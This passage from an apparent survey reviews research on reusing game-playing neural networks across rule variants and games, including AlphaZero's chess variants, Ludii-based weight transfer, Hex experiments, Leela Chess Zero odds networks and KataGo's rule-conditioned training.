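Tomašev and colleagues acknowledged that they could not formally measure each network's strength, because the variants had no established opponents to test against. They relied partly on Kramnik's assessment of the games. Since most of the rule changes were minor, they thought it reasonable to assume that the networks were similarly strong. They also said that some variants might have benefited from different settings, because game length and the number of legal moves vary between them.

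Training the Torpedo and classical networks with the same 800 simulations limits what the draw rates can show. In every variant, AlphaZero drew more often when it had longer to think, so weaker play probably means more games with a winner. Torpedo has more moves to consider, so its network may be less well trained than the classical one. Some of Torpedo's extra wins and losses could reflect mistakes that a stronger network would avoid.

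Indirect evidence suggests that training from scratch gives consistent results. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), the full AlphaZero paper, reported similar performance across repeated training runs. This makes it less likely that an unlucky start weakened one of the variant networks, but it does not show that the same settings suit all nine variants equally well.

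### A reusable algorithm and a reusable network

DeepMind reused the training algorithm, search, network design and settings for each variant. It discarded all the weights, including what the classical network had learned about checkmates, endgames and tactics that the new rule did not affect. The study is therefore good evidence that the algorithm is reusable, but it does not test whether a trained network is.

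The original AlphaZero also used a separate network, trained from scratch, for each of chess, shogi and Go, which differ from each other much more than the chess variants do. In the 2018 paper, training took 9 hours for chess, about 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. The only settings that differed between games were the amount of random exploration and the schedule for lowering the learning rate. AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, and it won 91.2% of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero.

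Plaat distinguishes the generality of AlphaZero's design from transfer between games. The design worked for three games once people had adapted the input and output layers, but "strict transfer learning was not achieved", and a trained shogi network can't play Go well. He still finds the design's generality remarkable, because earlier champion programs for chess and shogi had relied on years of game-specific work.

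Training from scratch was a choice for the chess variants, whereas the chess and Go networks have inputs of different sizes, so neither could play the other's game without being modified.

Even settings don't always carry over between games. Braun considered tuning the chess program on small Go boards, where experiments take less compute, but dropped the idea after some exploratory games. Games on these boards were short and strongly favored the first player, and the program learned to estimate the value of positions quickly, so settings that worked well there seemed unlikely to suit chess.

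### Why starting afresh suited the study

*Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero* compares rules on the stated assumption that if everything except the list of legal moves stays the same, differences in results reflect the rules. Starting the variant networks from classical weights would have undermined the comparison, because they would have had more total training than the classical network and would have learned some of their play from a different game.

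In self-capture chess, the network's opening policy was fairly close to the classical one. Because the network was trained from scratch and had never played classical chess, the similarity must come from what the two games have in common. If the researchers had fine-tuned a classical network instead, they could not have told whether the familiar openings were still good or merely left over from its earlier training.

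A project with another aim might reasonably keep the weights. Qi (2026), in *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess*, proposed that threefold repetition, normally a draw, should be a loss for White if White is responsible for it. To study the rule, Qi trained a network to predict Stockfish's evaluations of about 362 million positions, then fine-tuned the same weights under the new rule, aiming to keep general chess knowledge and change only what the rule affects. Neither version of the network had fully converged, mainly for lack of computing power, so the experiment does not show how much retraining the rule requires.

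DeepMind's study doesn't show that fine-tuning would have failed, or that it would have needed fewer games. As with the Dota 2 patches, only a direct contest between a fine-tuned network and one trained from scratch could settle either question. The contest wouldn't need an established opponent, because both networks would play the same variant.

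## Copying trained weights into another variant or another game

In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021), Soemers, Mella and colleagues trained networks on sixteen board games with AlphaZero-style self-play. They copied the trained weights into networks for other games and variants, fine-tuned these networks, and had them play against networks trained from scratch on the new game.

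### Networks that fit any board

Many AlphaZero-style networks end in fully connected layers, which have separate weights for every square and therefore fit only one board size. Soemers and colleagues used fully convolutional networks, which have no such layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters, here 3×3 blocks of weights, at every square, so the filters don't change when the board grows. A network for Gomoku, in which players try to get five stones in a row, has 180,472 weights on both a 9×9 and a 19×19 board.

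The policy's output grids grow with the board, but the value estimate must be a single number, so the network first reduces each of its internal grids to summary figures, such as an average, in a step called global pooling. In a separate test with 24 hours of training per network, these designs were among the strongest in most games, so the flexibility did not seem to reduce playing strength.

### Matching channels by meaning

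Games also differ in how many input grids, or channels, a network needs. In these experiments, shogi needed 38 and Minishogi, which has a 5×5 board and fewer types of piece, needed 30.

To work out which channels correspond, the team used Ludii, a program that can run any board game written in its description language. Ludii included over 500 games in 2021, and over 1,000 when *Towards a General Transfer Approach for Policy-Value Networks* (Soemers, Mella and colleagues, 2023) extended the work. Ludii builds the channels for every game the same way, so channels for general facts, such as whose turn it is, match automatically.

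Channels for pieces match if the pieces have the same name. Shogi's lance and knight don't exist in Minishogi, so when the weights come from Minishogi, a program finds the most similar old piece by comparing Ludii's descriptions of how the pieces work. The descriptions are trees, and the program counts the edits needed to turn one tree into another.

The copying itself is simple. The first layer computes each of its outputs as

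output *k* = *b*ₖ + Σⱼ *W*ₖⱼ ∗ *x*ⱼ

where *x*ⱼ is input channel *j*, *W*ₖⱼ is the filter for that channel, and ∗ means sliding the filter across the board. If channel *j* of the new game matches channel *i* of the old one, the new network receives the old filter:

*W*′ₖⱼ = *W*ₖᵢ

If a new channel has no match, its filters start at zero if the network will play without further training, and at random values if it will be trained. Old channels without a match are discarded. The deeper layers are copied unchanged.

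As with OpenAI's surgery, the aim is to preserve the old behaviour. If the two games differed only in the order of their channels, the new network would play exactly like the old one. But a match only means that two channels hold the same kind of data. For example, the black-stone channels in Go and Hex match, although good arrangements of stones differ greatly between the two games.

The program must also match the output channels. In Hex or Go, a move places a stone, and a single channel covers all moves. In chess or shogi, a piece moves from one square to another, and Ludii uses 49 channels for different directions and distances. When weights go from a placement game to a movement game, the program copies the one channel 49 times. When they go from a movement game to a placement game, it keeps only the channel for moves that end where they began. Movement games rarely use that channel,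 so the transfer discards almost everything the policy's last layer learned about moves.

### Results for variants of the same game

Soemers and colleagues trained every network for 20 hours on 8 GPUs and 80 processor cores. Each copied network then played 300 games under the new rules against the network trained on those rules, with both sides running 800 search iterations per move. The team tested the copies twice, first with no further training and then after another 20 hours of self-play on the new game.

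Nine of the games came in two to six variants each, which gives 150 combinations of an old variant and a new one. The table below counts the published results. Chance alone can shift a 300-game score by about six percentage points, so "ahead" means a score of at least 56% and "behind" means at most 44%.

| Main change | Combinations | Ahead with no further training | Ahead after fine-tuning | Behind after fine-tuning |
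|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger board | 54 | 23 | 47 | 2 |
| Smaller board | 54 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Different board shape | 20 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Different winning condition | 22 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

Moving a trained network to a larger board often worked immediately. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. A network trained on an 11×11 board won every game on the 13×13 and 19×19 boards against networks trained on those boards. But in Breakthrough, a race to the opponent's back row, the network from the 6×6 board won no games on the 8×8 board.

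The frozen networks did much worse when the winning condition changed. In Misère Hex, the player who connects their two sides loses. Networks trained on ordinary Hex won none of their games under this rule, and the Misère network won none under the ordinary rule. One would expect this from a value estimate that rates lost positions as won.

After fine-tuning, however, the 11×11 Hex network won 98% of its games in Misère Hex. A plausible reason is that a player who must avoid connecting still has to recognise which stones are about to connect, so fine-tuning could keep the network's ability to detect connections and reverse how they affect its moves.

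The other changes of this kind came from Broken Line, a game about forming diagonal lines, where the required length varied from three to six. All twelve scores after fine-tuning were close to 50%. Most of the matches may have been draws, in which case the scores are weak evidence about transfer.

### Why larger boards looked so easy

Transferred networks succeed on larger boards partly because their opponents are weak. Twenty hours allow less training on a large board, because the network takes longer to evaluate each position, Ludii takes longer to process the rules and the games last longer. Some of the large-board networks were clearly undertrained. The Hex network trained on 13×13 lost all its games on that board to networks trained only on 9×9 and 11×11.

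The results of an earlier study suggest the opposite. In *A Transferable Neural Network for Hex*, Gao, Yan and colleagues (2018) trained networks on recorded games between Hex programs instead of self-play. They then combined the networks with search and tested them on every board against the same outside opponent, an established Hex program called MoHex 2.0. The table shows how often the fully trained networks won.

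| Training board | Wins on 9×9 | Wins on 11×11 | Wins on 13×13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 72.8% | 65.7% | 54.1% |
| 13×13 | 67.9% | 76.4% | 74.9% |

The win rate of the network trained on the 9×9 board was 21 percentage points lower on the 13×13 board than that of the network trained there, while the 13×13 network was only 5 points behind on the 9×9 board. Gao and colleagues concluded that transferring to a larger board is harder than transferring to a smaller one. The two studies are compatible, since a copied network can lose a lot of skill on a larger board and still beat an opponent that has barely begun training there.

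Gao and colleagues also found that the policy transferred to the larger board better than the estimates of how good each move was. When they replaced those estimates with MoHex's method of playing out games, the small-board network's win rate on 13×13 rose from 54.1% to 63.5%. One likely reason is that choosing a sensible move often depends on nearby stones, while judging who will win requires following a chain across the whole board.

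### Transfer between different games

Soemers and colleagues also copied networks between different games in 96 combinations, such as from Gomoku to Connect6, where players place two stones per turn and need six in a row. In 79 of these combinations, the copied network won less than 5% of its games before any further training.

The main exception was Minishogi to shogi, where the copied network won 97% of its games against the shogi network without ever having trained on shogi. This does not mean that it played shogi well, because the shogi network must have been very weak after its 20 hours of training. Even a network trained on Hasami Shogi won 53% of its games against it. Hasami Shogi has the same board size as shogi, but it has only one type of piece, and captured pieces never return to play. The shogi network had 3.2 million weights to train, compared with 188,296 for the Hasami Shogi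 network. Training on Minishogi evidently did help, since the network copied from it did far better than the one from Hasami Shogi.

After 20 hours of fine-tuning on shogi, the difference between the two networks had disappeared. The one from Minishogi won 87% of its games and the one from Hasami Shogi won 89%. Both were narrower than the shogi network, because the researchers set the width of the inner layers according to the number of input channels in the original game. When they adjusted the copies to equal width before fine-tuning, the scores fell to 65% and 67%. Much of the original lead may therefore have come from the copies' smaller size, since a smaller network can get through more training in the same time.

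Line games gave more encouraging results. The Gomoku network won 37% of its Connect6 games before training on Connect6, and fine-tuning raised this to 95%. In a second set of runs, it reached 93%. A network from Squava, another line game, was less consistent, scoring 94% on Connect6 in the first set and 41% in the second, after only a small change in network width.

### Negative transfer from Diagonal Hex

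The worst results came from Diagonal Hex, which uses the same stones and aim as Hex but counts connections differently. Two cells connect only if they lie diagonally, meaning that a single cell edge runs from a corner of one to a corner of the other, whereas in ordinary Hex neighbouring cells connect.

With no further training, the copied networks won nothing in Hex on any board except 19×19, where they won between 9% and 28%. Fine-tuning helped some of them and left others far behind. These are the scores in ordinary Hex after 20 hours of it:

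| Diagonal Hex board | 7×7 Hex | 9×9 Hex | 11×11 Hex | 13×13 Hex | 19×19 Hex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 51% | 59% | 15% | 99% | 80% |
| 9×9 | 52% | 50% | 19% | 100% | 71% |
| 11×11 | 46% | 20% | 6% | 97% | 41% |
| 13×13 | 47% | 57% | 5% | 0% | 20% |
| 19×19 | 45% | 55% | 29% | 0% | 45% |

Soemers and colleagues suggest two causes, one of which is the connection rule. A filter that detects a useful link in Diagonal Hex responds to stones that may not be linked in Hex, so training has to undo much of what the early layers learned.

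The distribution of results can also differ between games. Ties are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex and impossible in Hex. If most training games end in a tie, a network can keep its error low by predicting 0 for nearly every position. These predictions give the search almost no guidance when training starts on Hex, so the first self-play games would be poor training data.

The quality of the old networks probably mattered too. Those from the 13×13 and 19×19 boards had learned little even about Diagonal Hex, since they lost every game of it on the three smaller boards. After transfer to 13×13 Hex, they lost all 300 games to an undertrained opponent that had started from random weights. The networks from smaller boards had the same rule to unlearn, but they won almost every game there.

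A second set of runs helps show which results are reliable. It was meant to give the copied networks the same width as their opponents, but Hex and Diagonal Hex networks already have equal widths, so for these games it repeats the first set. Both 0% results on the 13×13 board stayed at 0%. The 6% result on the 11×11 board rose to 42%, so that failure looks much less severe.

In tests on variants of a single game, the team also tried resetting the final layers before fine-tuning, hoping that more random play at the start would help the agent unlearn harmful behaviour. The reset made little difference overall, which suggests that any harmful knowledge was also stored in earlier layers.

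### A head start, at a price

The fine-tuned networks had trained for 40 hours, 20 on the old game and 20 on the new one, while their opponents had trained for 20. Nobody trained an opponent for 40 hours on the new game, so a win shows that the old weights gave a head start, but not that learning two games in turn takes less training than learning the second one directly.

This matters little to a team whose game has just changed, because it has already trained the old network. A team that wants a shogi program and is deciding whether to begin with Minishogi needs the missing comparison, against an opponent trained for 40 hours. The extra training also makes negative transfer more striking, because those networks lost despite having had twice as much of it.

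Comparisons of learning speed should also count the earlier training. Gao and colleagues trained a Hex network for 100 passes through 9×9 data, then fine-tuned it on 13×13 games. After ten passes through the 13×13 data, it won 72% of its games against MoHex. A network with random initial weights needed more than 40 passes to reach that level.

Reusing a trained strategy can help a lot even when the game and its rules stay the same. *Prism* (2026), which presents a method for moving strategies between agents, reports that a Go strategy taken from one agent and fine-tuned in another won 60% of games against the program GnuGo after 50,000 training steps. Training the same part of the agent from random weights gave a 27% win rate after 400,000 steps.

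Better tests would need opponents that have trained long enough to learn their own game. Faster software makes this training more practical. *Ludax* (2025) introduces a game description language, inspired by Ludii, that compiles board games into GPU code, although it supports fewer kinds of games than Ludii.

### From 5×5 chess to the full board

Convolutional networks suit games in which a player moves by choosing one place on the board. A chess move runs between two squares, so AlphaGateau, the program in Rigaux and Kashima's *Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation* (2024), treats the board as a graph. Each square is a node, and each move that some piece could make between two squares is an edge. The policy assigns a probability to each edge, so the same weights work on a 5×5 board, which has 455 edges, and on an ordinary board, which has 1,858.

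Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv had already put a graph network into AlphaZero's training loop in *Train on Small, Play the Large* (2021). Rigaux and Kashima report that this system trained ten times as fast as an AlphaZero baseline but was tested only on Othello and Gomoku.

AlphaGateau first learned chess on a 5×5 board, in 100 rounds of 1,024 self-play games. It then trained for 100 rounds of 256 games on the full board. Rigaux and Kashima rated it on 8×8 chess throughout:

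| Stage | Elo rating on the 8×8 board |
|---|---|
| After 5×5 training only | 807 ± 46 |
| After a couple of rounds on 8×8 | 1181 ± 50 |
| After 100 rounds on 8×8 | 1876 ± 47 |

These ratings come from games among the researchers' own networks, so they are not on the same scale as human ratings. For comparison, a small AlphaZero network reached 667 after 500 rounds on the full board, though Rigaux and Kashima put little effort into tuning it.

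Part of the early success comes from the inputs. The network receives labels for every edge that show whether the move is legal and which types of piece could make it, so it didn't have to work out from 5×5 games how a rook moves across eight squares. Its judgement carried over less well. In one published game, the network trained only on the small board seemed to undervalue a knight. The researchers suspect this was because a knight has less room to move on 5×5.

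The experiment doesn't show that starting on a smaller board saved any work. The two stages took 55 and 135 hours on six GPUs, or about 1,140 GPU-hours. A version of AlphaGateau half as deep, trained only on the full board, reached a similar strength in a similar number of rounds. At its average speed, 100 rounds would have taken about 525 GPU-hours. This comparison is unfair to transfer because the deeper network takes more compute to run, but Rigaux and Kashima didn't train an equally deep network from scratch on the full board. They also trained each network only once.

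### Chess with missing pieces

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, is a practical example of transfer. Its developers wanted it to play strong humans while starting a piece down. The board, moves and winning condition stay the same, but normal training contains few positions in which one side is a knight down and still has to play for a win.

*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how the developers fine-tuned existing networks on games played without a knight. The opponent was an engine that imitated strong human play, so the new network adapted to human opponents as well as to the missing piece. In an unofficial match at a knight's disadvantage, it beat grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman with 14 wins, 2 losses and 2 draws.

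Before this, the program used a standard network with a setting called Contempt, which adjusts play for a weaker opponent. A member of the project writes in the forum thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the specialised networks were much stronger. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) says the new network needs to search fewer positions to find reasonable moves. None of these accounts includes a network trained from scratch for the same handicap.

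A specialised network can also play with a handicap it was not trained on. In 2026 the Leela Chess Zero project offered games in which Leela started without its queen and the human without a knight. It had no network for this handicap, so it used one trained for games without a rook. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the program scored over 86% in its first 300 or so fast games, mostly against international masters. At a slightly slower speed, it lost 20–14 to Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, and no other participant reached an even score.

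### When old knowledge brings no lasting lead

O'Connor, Hoag and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler kind of transfer in *Evolutionary Transfer Learning for Dragonchess*. They took hand-made evaluation rules from the chess engine Stockfish and applied them to Dragonchess, a fantasy version of chess played on three stacked 12×8 boards. They gave the dragon the value of a queen and scored positions with tables made for 8×8 boards. The result played badly until an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and varies the best of many trial settings, adjusted the numbers.

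A follow-up, *Temporal-Difference Learning for Dragonchess* (O'Connor, Hoag and colleagues, 2026), compared the adjusted rules with an evaluation that started with no chess knowledge and learned from 22,000 games of self-play. The self-taught evaluation won 50.3% of the 576 decisive games between them. Against a third player with hand-set piece values, the adjusted rules won 74% of decisive games and the self-taught evaluation won 60%.

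These programs adjust 14 and 40 numbers respectively, compared with millions in a neural network, so the result may not extend to larger systems. It fits the idea that starting from trained weights helps most when training from scratch would stop early. If self-play has time to learn everything the evaluation can express, the old weights add little.

### What predicts success

How well a copied network plays before further training is only a rough guide to how well it will play afterwards. Among the 150 combinations of variants that Soemers and colleagues tested, 63 began with a score below 5%. After fine-tuning, 26 of these were ahead of the network trained from scratch and 10 were behind. Of the other 87, 50 finished ahead and 4 behind. A poor start raises the risk of negative transfer, but most networks that began badly still matched or beat the one trained from scratch.

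A better predictor of transfer is whether local patterns keep their meaning. On a larger Hex board, neighbouring stones connect as before. Misère Hex keeps the same connections but reverses their value, which fine-tuning could often correct. Diagonal Hex changes which stones count as connected, even though the pieces, board and input channels are the same. A developer who judged similarity by the network's inputs would have expected transfer to Diagonal Hex to be at least as easy as transfer to a new board size.

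How much the old network has learned also matters. For Misère Hex on the 11×11 board, the network from 11×11 Hex reached 98% after fine-tuning, while the one from 19×19 Hex, which had lost all its games on smaller boards, reached 3%. The rule change was the same for both. OpenAI Five and AlphaZero had trained far longer than any of these networks, so their weights should be more useful after a small change. But a network trained from scratch would also need to train far longer for a fair comparison, and no one has run these tests on networks that strong.

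## Training one network on many rule sets

Fine-tuning, surgery and training from scratch all begin after the rules have changed. Developers can also prepare in advance by varying the rules during training and giving the network the current rules as an input. The best-documented example is KataGo, an open-source Go program modelled on AlphaZero. As Wu explains in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), one KataGo network plays under several versions of the rules and on many board sizes. Almost all earlier reimplementations of AlphaZero for Go were built for a single board size and set of rules.

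### Why the network needs the rules as an input

Most of the policies described so far have the form

π(*a* | *o*)

where *a* is an action and *o* the observation. Rule conditioning adds a description of the rules, *r*:

π(*a* | *o*, *r*)

Varying the rules during training is not enough without this input. Training pushes the value estimate for a position towards the average result of the games that passed through it. If the network can't tell the rule sets apart, the best estimate it can learn is a blend:

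*v*(*o*) = Σᵣ *P*(*r* | *o*) · *v*(*o*, *r*)

Here *P*(*r* | *o*) is the share of those games that used rule set *r*.

Blending predictions across rule sets can cause large errors, as it does with komi, the points White receives for moving second. According to *AI opinions on "fairest" komi by board size*, which Wu posted under the name lightvector, KataGo's win rate for Black on a 9×9 board under Japanese rules is about 70% when komi is 5.5 and 26% when it is 6.5. A network trained equally on both, without komi as an input, would predict 48% for the empty board in either case. With komi as an input, it can learn both figures and give a sensible estimate for a value between 5.5 and 6.5.

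Sometimes the observation reveals which rules apply. If a pawn has just moved sideways, for example, the game is not classical chess. A network with a memory, such as OpenAI Five's, could in principle collect such evidence as a game went on, but it would have none at the first move.

### The rules KataGo trains on

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture stones by surrounding them and score the area they control. Rule sets differ on details. Ko rules prevent endless repetition. "Positional superko" forbids any repeated position, while "situational superko" forbids it only if the same player is to move. Some rule sets also allow suicide, a move that removes the player's own stones. For the 2019 network, each training game drew its settings at random:

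| Setting | How the program chose it |
|---|---|
| Ko rule | Positional or situational superko, equally often |
| Suicide | Allowed or forbidden, equally often |
| Board | 19×19 in 37.5% of games, rising to 50% after two days; otherwise 9×9 to 18×18, with larger boards more common |
| Komi | Normal distribution with mean 7 and standard deviation 1, or 10 in 5% of games |
| Handicap | Extra opening moves for Black in 5% of games |

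These settings imply that the run played about 2 million of its 4.2 million games on the full board and only about 40,000 on 9×9.

The network receives 18 grids, which show the stones and other facts about each point, and ten numbers that apply to the whole game. Five of the numbers record recent passes. The others give the komi divided by 15, the ko rule (two numbers), whether suicide is legal, and whether komi and board size together make an odd or even total. The first layer combines the grids, *s*, with the ten numbers, *g*:

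*h*ₖ(*x*) = (*W*ₖ ∗ *s*)(*x*) + **u**ₖ · *g*

The first term applies a 5×5 filter around point *x*, so it depends on nearby stones, while the second is the same at every point. Switching suicide from forbidden to allowed therefore shifts each of the layer's outputs by a constant across the whole board, and later layers can learn what that shift means for a particular arrangement of stones.

One of the grids marks which points are on the board, and global pooling gives the network the board's size more directly. KataGo's pooling layers compute a grid's mean, its maximum, and its mean multiplied by (*b* − 14)/10, where *b* is the board's width. If the mean is 2, the third number is 1 on a 19×19 board and −1 on a 9×9 board, so the network can respond differently to the same mean on boards of different sizes.

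KataGo has since added a simpler ko rule and territory scoring that closely imitates Japanese rules, according to its current rules document. Later runs also trained on boards as small as 7×7. The run that began in November 2020 had produced 106 million training games by November 2026, according to KataGo's training site. The project switched its self-play to transformer networks in August 2026, and a single network still covers the different rules and board sizes.

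### The same empty board under different rules

The win rates that lightvector published come from one network with fixed weights. The table gives Black's chances on an empty board.

| Board and rules | Komi 5.5 | Komi 6 | Komi 6.5 | Komi 7 | Komi 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9, Japanese | 70% | 48% | 26% | 17% | 13% |
| 9×9, Chinese | 69% | 69% | 70% | 41% | 13% |
| 13×13, Japanese | 59% | 52% | 45% | 38% | 31% |
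| 13×13, Chinese | 59% | 59% | 60% | 45% | 31% |
| 19×19, Japanese | 56% | 52% | 49% | 45% | 42% |
| 19×19, Chinese | 55% | 56% | 56% | 49% | 41% |

Under Chinese rules, the players normally divide every point of the board between them. On a board with an odd number of points, Black's margin before komi is therefore nearly always odd, so komi of 5.5, 6 and 6.5 produce the same winners. KataGo's estimates under Chinese rules are flat over that range and drop at 7, while its estimates under Japanese rules fall at every step. The estimates therefore reflect how komi, scoring and board size combine. KataGo was helped by an input that encodes whether the total is odd or even, and the estimates come from long searches rather than the network alone.

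The full board had roughly ten times as many training games as any other size, but the win rates change smoothly from one size to the next. lightvector takes this as a sign that KataGo plays about equally well on all the larger boards, and guesses from expert intuition that sizes from 13×13 up share more than 95% of their knowledge. Testing this guess would require a separate network for each size.

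### What the variety costs

Nobody has measured how much strength KataGo loses on the standard board by training with randomised settings. Wu thought these settings very likely had "only a limited effect" on learning efficiency and strength. He tested six other features of the program by removing each in a two-day run, but he did not train a network on 19×19 alone.

KataGo was strong on the standard game. With equal search, it won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero for Go, after training with about a fiftieth of the computation. But KataGo also had many improvements unrelated to rule variety, so the match is weak evidence of how much extra training the variety required. About half of its training games were on boards smaller than 19×19. If those games taught the network nothing useful for 19×19, a network trained only on that size could have reached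 the same strength with about half as many games. This suggests that the variety no more than roughly doubled the number of games needed, unless the rule sets also interfered with each other or competed for space in the network.

The drawback of using one network is easier to see on 9×9, which got less than 1% of the 2019 run's games. KataGo's developer acknowledged in the forum thread *A new run of KataGo released* that the general network did not match programs trained specially for that size. In 2023 the project fine-tuned a network on 9×9 positions for several months. It became more accurate there, but according to KataGo's release note, its evaluation of 19×19 positions drifted and it seemed to have forgotten some standard corner sequences. In its May 2026 release, the project still directed users to special networks for 9×9 and for boards larger than 19×19.

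### Boards larger than any in training

KataGo's network is convolutional, so it can run on board sizes it never trained on. KataGo's developer writes in the forum thread *Large board go (21x21 and up)* that the only question is whether the network's local filters still combine to produce good moves. In 2020 the project released a version for boards up to 29×29. According to the release note, this version was expected to play better at 21×21 than at 29×29, its score estimates would be noisier, and it might have trouble with very large groups of stones.

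Later tests support this. In the thread *Game programs for boards more than 19x19*, a player posting as Friday9i compares the official network's performance in 2025 with that of a version fine-tuned on boards up to 50×50.

| Board | Official network | Lead of the large-board network |
|---|---|---|
| 19×19 | Within its training range | About 25 Elo |
| 25×25 | Strong | About 200 Elo |
| 29×29 | Occasional errors, such as passing too early | About 600 Elo |
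| 30×30 to 40×40 | Frequent errors | Wins nearly always |
| Above 40×40 | Needs almost constant human supervision | No figure given |

The 200-point Elo deficit at 25×25 means scoring about 24% against the network that trained at that size, so the play there is strong only in a relative sense. The decline is gradual, though, and most of the skill remains with six extra rows. A smaller experimental network, listed on KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, shows the same pattern on smaller boards. It trained only on boards up to 15×15, and on 19×19 it is weak for a program but may still be strong by the standards of human amateurs.

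The official network plays quite well on a 7×50 board, even though one side is far longer than any it trained on. That board has 350 points, close to the standard board's 361, so total area may matter more than side length.

The large-board network took more than a year to train on three GPUs. Unlike the 9×9 specialist, it lost no strength on 19×19. About 85% of its training data came from KataGo's ordinary games, which probably preserved its existing skill while it learned the new sizes.

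### One transformer for three games

Board sizes and komi are variations on one game. In *AlphaViT*, Fujita (2025) trained a single transformer to play three games, Connect 4, Gomoku and Othello, through AlphaZero-style self-play. The transformer splits the board into patches, so it accepts boards of different sizes. An extra input, the "game token", identifies the game.

Fujita compared the shared network with AlphaViT networks trained on one game each and with a small AlphaZero trained for each board on the same consumer hardware. The ratings come from tournaments after 1,000 rounds of training. Both kinds of AlphaViT trained only on the larger boards, which are listed in the first three rows, while a separate AlphaZero trained on the board in each row.

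| Game | AlphaZero | AlphaViT, one game | AlphaViT, three games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect 4 | 2114 | 1846 | 1950 |
| Gomoku, 9×9 | 2038 | 1966 | 2024 |
| Othello, 8×8 | 1996 | 2017 | 1910 |
| Connect 4, 5×4 | 1769 | 1517 | 1402 |
| Gomoku, 6×6 | 1807 | 1645 | 1656 |
| Othello, 6×6 | 2034 | 1819 | 1090 |

On the larger boards, sharing one network among three games did little harm to playing strength. The shared network did better than the single-game AlphaViT in two games and worse in one. A version with twice as many layers, trained for longer, averaged between 42 and 72 points below AlphaZero. It had 19.6 million weights, compared with AlphaZero's 7.1 million. The shared network updated on a batch from each game in turn, so it probably had about three times as much training in total as a single-game network.

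Training on three games did not prepare the network for a different board size. On 6×6 Othello, it rated below a simple minimax program (1363), while the network trained only on 8×8 Othello kept most of its strength. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) similarly distinguishes sharing one policy across many games from transferring it to an unseen game, and treats transfer as an additional test.

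The game token is a list of 512 numbers, all 0 except for a single 1 whose position identifies the game. In KataGo, experience with komi of 6 and 7 helps the network play with komi of 6.5, because 6.5 lies between them. The fourth position in Fujita's list has no such relation to the first three. A developer could assign it to Hex, but the token would give the network no information about Hex until it had trained on the game.

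### Agents that read an item's properties

A video game patch often changes what existing items do. *Deep policy networks for NPC behaviors that adapt to changing design parameters* (Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov, 2020) studied this in DeepCrawl, a turn-based dungeon game in which characters fight and pick up weapons and potions. In the original design, the network received each item as an identification number and had to learn from experience that, for example, item 12 was a good sword. If the designers weakened that sword, its number stayed the same, so the developers had to retrain the agents after each such change.

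The new agents instead received the item's type and its bonuses to health, attack, defence and dexterity. The game drew new bonuses at random for every training episode, so memorising particular items did not help. Sestini and colleagues tried two designs, one convolutional and one with a transformer layer. For comparison, they trained the old design in the same randomised game, giving each combination of bonuses its own number. All the agents therefore trained on varied items, and the main difference was whether they received the items' properties as input.

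The researchers then replaced the random items with two fixed sets of three weapon strengths. One set had evenly spaced bonuses of +2, 0 and −2. In the other, the best weapon was much stronger than the others, with bonuses of +5, −2 and −3. The table gives the range of win rates against the old design across three character classes.

| Items in the test | Convolutional design | Transformer design |
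|---|---|---|
| Random, as in training | 58–62% | 56–60% |
| Evenly spaced | 56–58% | 57–58% |
| One far stronger | 63–67% | 64–66% |

Each win rate comes from 100 fights, so the smaller differences could be chance, but the new designs won most of the fights in all 18 pairings. Their lead was largest where choosing the right weapon mattered most. Reading the properties added little training time in the convolutional design, which took 1.36 minutes per 100 training episodes, compared with 1.10 for the old design and 3.31 for the transformer.

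The study has no agent retrained on the new items, so it doesn't show how much skill the new agents lost. They also learned by fighting an opponent that moved at random, not by self-play. The test was also mild because the convolutional design has a separate input for each possible value of a bonus, including +5. Only the frequency of the values and their combinations had changed.

### Changes that have no input

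Rule conditioning covers only the features that designers thought to vary. Sestini and colleagues note that if DeepCrawl's developers gave items a fifth property, they would have to retrain both new network designs, although the transformer's structure would not need to change.

Around the start of 2021, the KataGo project corrected its version of Japanese rules, which had mishandled a rare situation involving two kos. The networks had no input that distinguished the old version from the new one. According to KataGo's rules document, networks from before the correction may misjudge such positions even in an updated program.

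Some unforeseen rule changes need no new training. Many Chinese tournaments ban a particular repeating sequence of captures, and according to the same document, existing networks should handle this ban without modification. The sequence is rare, and the banned move would not be among the legal moves that a program searches.

Supporting a board whose left and right edges join is much harder. A programmer can make the edges adjacent in the simulator, but the network's filters still process them as a full board's width apart. In the thread *Question about KataGo*, a user wanted to try this, and lightvector advised rewriting parts of the low-level GPU code as well.

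New winning conditions have also required new networks. KataGomo adapts KataGo's code to games including Gomoku, Hex and NoGo. NoGo uses Go's board, stones and capture rule, but the first player to capture loses. KataGo has no input for that rule. In *Recent Releases of katagomo*, hzyhhzy describes a 2025 NoGo network trained on about 9 million games on the 9×9 board.

Developers can sometimes reuse an input intended for something else. In "kill-all" Go, Black starts with a large number of stones and tries to prevent White from keeping any group alive. A developer fine-tuned a KataGo network for this game with a modified encoding of the komi. According to KataGo's page, the network should also run in the ordinary program if the user sets komi to 20, where the two encodings happen to match, rather than to a value near 360. The value 20 then has a meaning that has little to do with komi and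 that the network learned only through fine-tuning.

Widening the set of foreseen changes also makes training harder. *GameSmith* (2026) trains a language model by self-play on many game variants, each defined by its rules, board size and how the program encodes it. A rule can change which moves are legal, what they do or who wins. Training compares each game's result with an expected result, which depends on the variant and on whether the player moves first or second. A training run visits most variants only a few times, so there is little data for estimating the expected result in each.

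## Language models in games whose rules they have not met

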